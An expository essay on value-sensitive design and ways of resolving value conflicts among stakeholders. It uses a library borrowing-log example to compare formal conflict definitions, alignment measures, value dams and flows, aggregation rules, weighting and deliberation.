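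Two people come into conflict when they need incompatible things from the same system, however close or far apart their values are on Schwartz's circle. Schwartz's questionnaire doesn't cover those needs because it has no questions about systems. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, point out that a tension can arise within a single value, because respecting one person's autonomy may get in the way of respecting another's. For example, a parent who wants to bring up a child without interference and a teenager who wants to choose library books freely may both put self-direction first, so the circle shows no distance between them. A reader who loves tradition and one who loves novelty are on opposite sides of the circle, yet they can share a library for years without conflict because they borrow different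 books.

VSD practitioners ask about conflicts between values. In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues look for tensions within individuals, between individuals, between a person and a group, and between institutions or nations. One of their examples is an ecovillage where using email conflicted with the community's commitment to equal access to information, because some members had little money or technical skill. But they concede that how to balance competing values is "not obvious".

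### What counts as a conflict

Computer scientists have tried to define value conflicts precisely enough for a program to detect them. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, start from Schwartz's remark that pursuing one value helps some values and hinders others. They give each value a level that an action can raise, lower or leave alone, depending on the situation. Two values can then be related in three ways:

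- They *conflict* under an action in a situation if one rises and the other falls.
- They *conform* if both rise or both fall.
- They *inherently conflict* if, for every possible action in every situation, they either conflict or both stay the same.

Frugality and quality conflict in some situations but not in others. Suppose you value both, and a shop sells a flimsy plastic table for $100 and a sturdy wooden one for $200. Buying the plastic table promotes frugality at the expense of quality, so the two values conflict. If the shop halves the price of the wooden table, buying it promotes both.

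A single action that helps both values is enough to rule out an inherent conflict, so the definition depends on which actions are available. Here is how the library's options might affect two values:

| Action | Teenager's independence | Child's safety, as the parent sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Show parents the log | Falls | Rises |
| Hide the log | Rises | Falls |
| Hide the log and train staff to help a teenager who asks | Rises | Rises |

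With only the first two options, the values would count as inherently conflicting. The third option removes that conflict without changing anyone's values. This supports the advice in Friedman and colleagues' survey that designers should usually treat a tension as a constraint on the design rather than an either/or choice.

Chhogyal and colleagues think some pairs of values are inherent opposites, such as a free market and a regulated economy. This example is doubtful, because a law that breaks up a monopoly adds regulation and may also make the market freer. They say that two sets of values conflict only if one set contains the inherent opposite of something in the other. By that test, the parent and the teenager wouldn't be in conflict, since safety and independence sometimes rise together. A program can apply the test without knowing which action anyone is considering, but the test misses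 most of the disputes a designer will meet.

The model also records only whether a value rises or falls, not by how much. If showing the log makes the parent slightly calmer and the teenager miserable, the model records one rise and one fall.

### Measuring how far a norm serves a value

Other researchers also measure how much a norm promotes a value. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) represent a value as a preference for some states of the world over others. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, they then judge a norm by how much the preference increases when the world moves from one state to the next under that norm.

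Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, build on this idea. For one person and one value, they give each step from state to state a number between −1 and 1, where a positive number means the new state is better. A path is a series of steps. A norm changes which steps can happen, much as a 20 per cent income tax changes what happens to your bank balance on payday. Their measure is:

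alignment of a norm with a value = average over all paths of (average preference change per step)

One example is a self-driving car. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe and nothing changes, so the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can go from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and from unsafe to an accident (−0.4). The average over four possible paths is about −0.22, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

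The measure counts only changes, not levels, so a car that has already crashed and stays crashed also scores 0. An accident lowers the score less on a long journey, because a total fall of 0.6 averages −0.3 over two steps but only −0.01 over sixty. Barez and Torr also assume that all paths are equally likely, which they call a simplification, and nobody had tested the measure on real cases when they published it.

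In a dispute between people, the more serious difficulty comes when the program combines their scores. Suppose the library lets parents open the log, and a parent is equally likely to look or not. Looking changes the teenager's privacy by −0.8 and the parent's sense of safety by +0.6, while not looking changes nothing. The expected changes are therefore −0.4 for the teenager and +0.3 for the parent, which average to −0.05. Keeping the log closed scores 0, so it stays closed. If the parent's +0.6 had been +0.9, the combined score would have been +0.025 and the library would have opened the log, even though the teenager's loss was the same.

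Barez and Torr combine people's preferences by averaging them, and they acknowledge that using a utilitarian or egalitarian method instead can profoundly affect the result. There may also be an earlier gap in how values are modelled. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) observe in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that researchers were combining individuals' values into group values before anyone had proposed a foundational computational model of human values.

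### Value dams and flows

VSD has one technique for choosing between designs, called value dams and flows. Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues introduced it in 2007, while working on a system for employees of a large software organisation to share code and knowledge. The employees' concerns included privacy, anonymity and reputation. These could clash, since someone asking a basic question may want to stay anonymous, while someone who answers it well may want the credit. According to Chen (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, the case showed that stakeholders can hold conflicting views even on similar values.

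The method has two steps:

1. Remove every option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object. These options are the value dams.
2. Among the options that remain, give prominence to those that many stakeholders find appealing. These are the value flows.

Miller and colleagues applied it to the organisation's policies as well as the software's features, which gives a team more possible solutions. For instance, a company could let the system record who asked each question but forbid managers to use the records in performance reviews.

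Other teams have since used the method on disputes more like the library's. Tamara Denning and colleagues showed heart patients rough models of ways to control wireless access to their implanted devices, including a password on a bracelet and one tattooed in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. They then ruled out the approaches patients found objectionable. Czeskis and colleagues used dams and flows to work out when a phone app for monitoring teenagers shouldn't collect data about them or pass it to their parents.

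*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) describes thresholds on a system's features as an example of value dams and a way to turn values into requirements. The library might set such a threshold by forbidding borrowing reports on fewer than fifty readers.

The method also needs a threshold for how many people must strongly object before a design is removed. Researchers have used roughly 7 to 10 per cent. Friedman and colleagues call this a heuristic and say the right figure is an open question. If 80 of 1,000 people strongly object to a design, a 7 per cent threshold removes it and a 10 per cent threshold keeps it.

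Neither figure protects very small groups. If teenagers make up 3 per cent of the library's members, a design would survive even if all of them strongly objected to it. The library could avoid this by applying the threshold within each group, but then the groups might together rule out every option, including the present system. People who know how the method works also have a reason to exaggerate their objections, because only strong objections can remove an option.

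### Three rules and three winners

Suppose the library has three designs for the log:

- **Design A** keeps each reader's full history for recommendations and shows parents nothing.
- **Design B** keeps loans for 30 days and tells parents how many books a child has out, but not the titles.
- **Design C** erases each loan when the book comes back, and until then shows parents the title.

Each group gives each design a score for support from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

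| Design | Readers | Librarians | Parents | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 4 |

If the library chooses the design with the highest total score, A wins with 20. If it chooses the design whose least satisfied group is best off, B wins with a lowest score of 5. If it first rules out any design that a group scores 2 or less, A is eliminated and C has the highest remaining total, 18.

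Everyone's opinions are the same in all three cases, so the rule decides the outcome. A reasonable person could defend any of the three rules. Choosing the highest total gives the most support overall, the second rule protects whichever group does worst, and the third prevents the others from imposing something that one group can hardly bear. Choosing among these aims is a value judgement that the library can't derive from the scores.

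The cutoff score within a rule also affects the outcome. If the library rejects designs only for a score of 1 or less, all of them remain and A wins. If the cutoff is 4 or less, A and C are rejected and B wins. If it is 5 or less, no design remains.

The library also has to decide who counts as a group, because treating all readers as one group can hide the objections of those with the most to lose. Most readers are adults, who may like C because it erases their loans promptly. The fifteen-year-old might hate C because a parent could see the title of the book about depression while it was on loan. Suppose teenagers become a fourth group and give A, B and C scores of 9, 6 and 1, and there are so few of them that the readers' average stays the same. The third rule now removes A because parents gave it a 2 and C because teenagers gave it a 1, so B wins.

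### Whether the scores can be added

Adding up scores makes sense only if an extra point means the same to everyone. The parents' 2 for design A could mean mild irritation or real fear. If parents use only part of the scale, so that each of their points stands for two of anyone else's, doubling their scores gives totals of 22 for A, 22 for B and 24 for C, and C wins. A program given only the original scores cannot determine whether to make this correction.

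Comparing totals requires a point to represent the same difference in satisfaction in every group, while the second rule, which compares lowest scores, requires a given score to mean the same level of satisfaction. If parents feel the same differences between designs as everyone else but report every score four points too low, correcting this adds four to every total, so A still wins on totals. But the lowest scores become 6 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C, so the second rule no longer separates A from B. A rule that strikes out low scores has the same requirement as the second rule, because it assumes that a 2 is an equally serious objection whoever gives it.

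The library could avoid the problem by using only each group's ranking of the designs. Readers and librarians both put A first, so A wins a majority vote among the three groups. But the vote treats the parents' strong dislike of A the same as a slight preference for another design.

Centred scores from Schwartz's questionnaire only compare a person's values with one another, so they don't solve the problem of weighing one person's values against another's. Centring removes differences in people's averages but not in how widely their answers vary. Suppose Eva uses the whole scale and has a centred score of +1.6 for security, while Tom stays near the middle and has +0.8 for self-directed thought. If the library added up the scores on each side of the dispute, Eva would outweigh Tom two to one, perhaps only because she gives more extreme answers.

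The library could rescale the scores to give everyone the same spread. That would mean deciding that everyone's values should count equally, which may be fair but is a moral decision rather than a measurement. Centred scores would still leave out how much each person has at stake, since someone can care deeply about security and lose nothing when the library hides its log.

Some philosophers doubt that all the relevant values can be measured on one scale, even for a single person. Values with no common measure are called incommensurable. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that representing values as utilities, or numbers for how good each outcome is, neglects this possibility. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues say that liberty and equality are incommensurable in some cases, and think VSD researchers have paid too little attention to the idea.

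Adding a small bonus to one option can help distinguish incommensurable values from equal ones. Suppose a librarian can't say whether protecting teenagers' confidentiality or supporting parents' guidance is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding a slightly lower fine for late books to one option should make that option better. If the librarian still can't choose, the two were probably not equal. A weighted sum can't represent this hesitation, because it always ranks one option higher or produces a tie that any bonus would break. The library still has to act, but it shouldn't describe its choice as the result of a calculation.

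### Who sets the weights

Treating the three groups equally in the example was already a choice of weights. If the library has 5,000 readers, 800 parents and 12 librarians, equal weight for each group gives one librarian over 400 times the influence of one reader. Equal weight for each person would give the librarians almost no say, although they have to run the system. C overtakes A on totals if parents' scores count for more than one and a half times everyone else's, so whoever sets that weight may have more influence than anyone who answers the survey.

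*An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) notes that a community's values can be difficult to select and weight fairly and transparently. Designers sometimes take the values from research literature, so the community may not have been asked. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) criticises VSD for leaving researchers to decide which stakeholders get priority. When designers have relied on unexamined intuitions about whom to include, the harm has often fallen on already marginalised communities.

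VSD's founders accept much of this. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues write in their workshop report that VSD projects have mostly not addressed power directly and have assumed that existing practices, policies or laws will lead people to do the right thing. Researchers also have power, because they decide whom to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding.

*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) uses an ethical matrix, borrowed from the bioethicist Ben Mepham, to make some of these decisions easier to see. Each row is a stakeholder, each column is a value, and each cell contains what that stakeholder needs for the system to respect that value. For a service that streams independent music, the usefulness column shows that listeners want cheap access and artists want to earn a living. An empty cell can prompt a team to ask whether it has forgotten somebody.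 Muhlenbach recommends including stakeholders that can't speak for themselves, such as animals and nature.

The matrix doesn't contain weights, so the software introduces them later. The music service recommends songs at a moderate distance from a listener's usual taste. Someone who likes trip hop might get dub or acid house, but not classical music. If listeners dislike the suggestions, the system moves closer to what they already know. Listeners can therefore adjust the balance through their reactions, while little-known artists depend on the company to steer recommendations towards them. Muhlenbach concludes that such a design can guarantee respect for values that seem contradictory, but a listener who rejects everything unfamiliar will leave little-known artists with less exposure.

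People who are present may still be unable to speak freely. Friedman and colleagues' survey mentions low-level employees, such as assembly-line workers, who have little control over a system and need a way to raise concerns with minimal risk. The library's teenager has a similar problem, because objecting to the log at a public meeting could reveal what the teenager wants to hide. The library could take anonymous comments or, since VSD allows for advocates, ask a youth worker to speak for teenagers. Because an advocate can misjudge people as easily as a designer can, the library would have to check that the youth worker had talked to some teenagers.

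### Deliberation

With the three rules, groups can only choose among designs that somebody has already drawn up. In a discussion, people can explain their scores and suggest new designs. The parents might say that they don't much care about titles but are afraid that nobody would notice a child in trouble. The librarians might then propose design D, which keeps loan records for 30 days, shows parents nothing, and includes training for staff to help any teenager who asks. If the groups scored D at 8, 7 and 7, it would win under all three rules, because it would have the highest total (22) and the highest minimum score (7), and no group would come near to vetoing it.

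Yurrita and colleagues favour this kind of negotiation when criteria are incompatible. They want it to include people other than technical specialists, and they tailor how they present evidence to what each group needs to know. A parent deciding about the log would probably learn more from a mock-up of the account page than from a description of the database.

Friedman, Harbers and colleagues leave open whether raising a dispute to the level of values helps. It probably does when people are arguing over a feature and haven't noticed that they want it for different reasons. It can also make things worse, because "privacy against safety" sounds like a contest that one side must lose, while people can negotiate the wording of an overdue notice.

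Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, not simply the preferences of its users or developers. For the library's chatbot, people would discuss what a good librarian owes a young reader. This question is easier to answer than how much a parent's worry should count against a teenager's embarrassment, and librarians have experience to draw on. But parents and librarians may disagree about the standard.

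Deliberation also favours people with free evenings and confidence in public speaking. Some people's interests are opposed, and more discussion won't change that. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues suggest that an ethical theory could then act as a check on the preferences of designers or the most powerful group. If the talks failed, the library board would still need a rule for deciding. It would do well to choose that rule and write down its reasons before anyone scores the designs, because afterwards each group will know which rule makes its favourite win.
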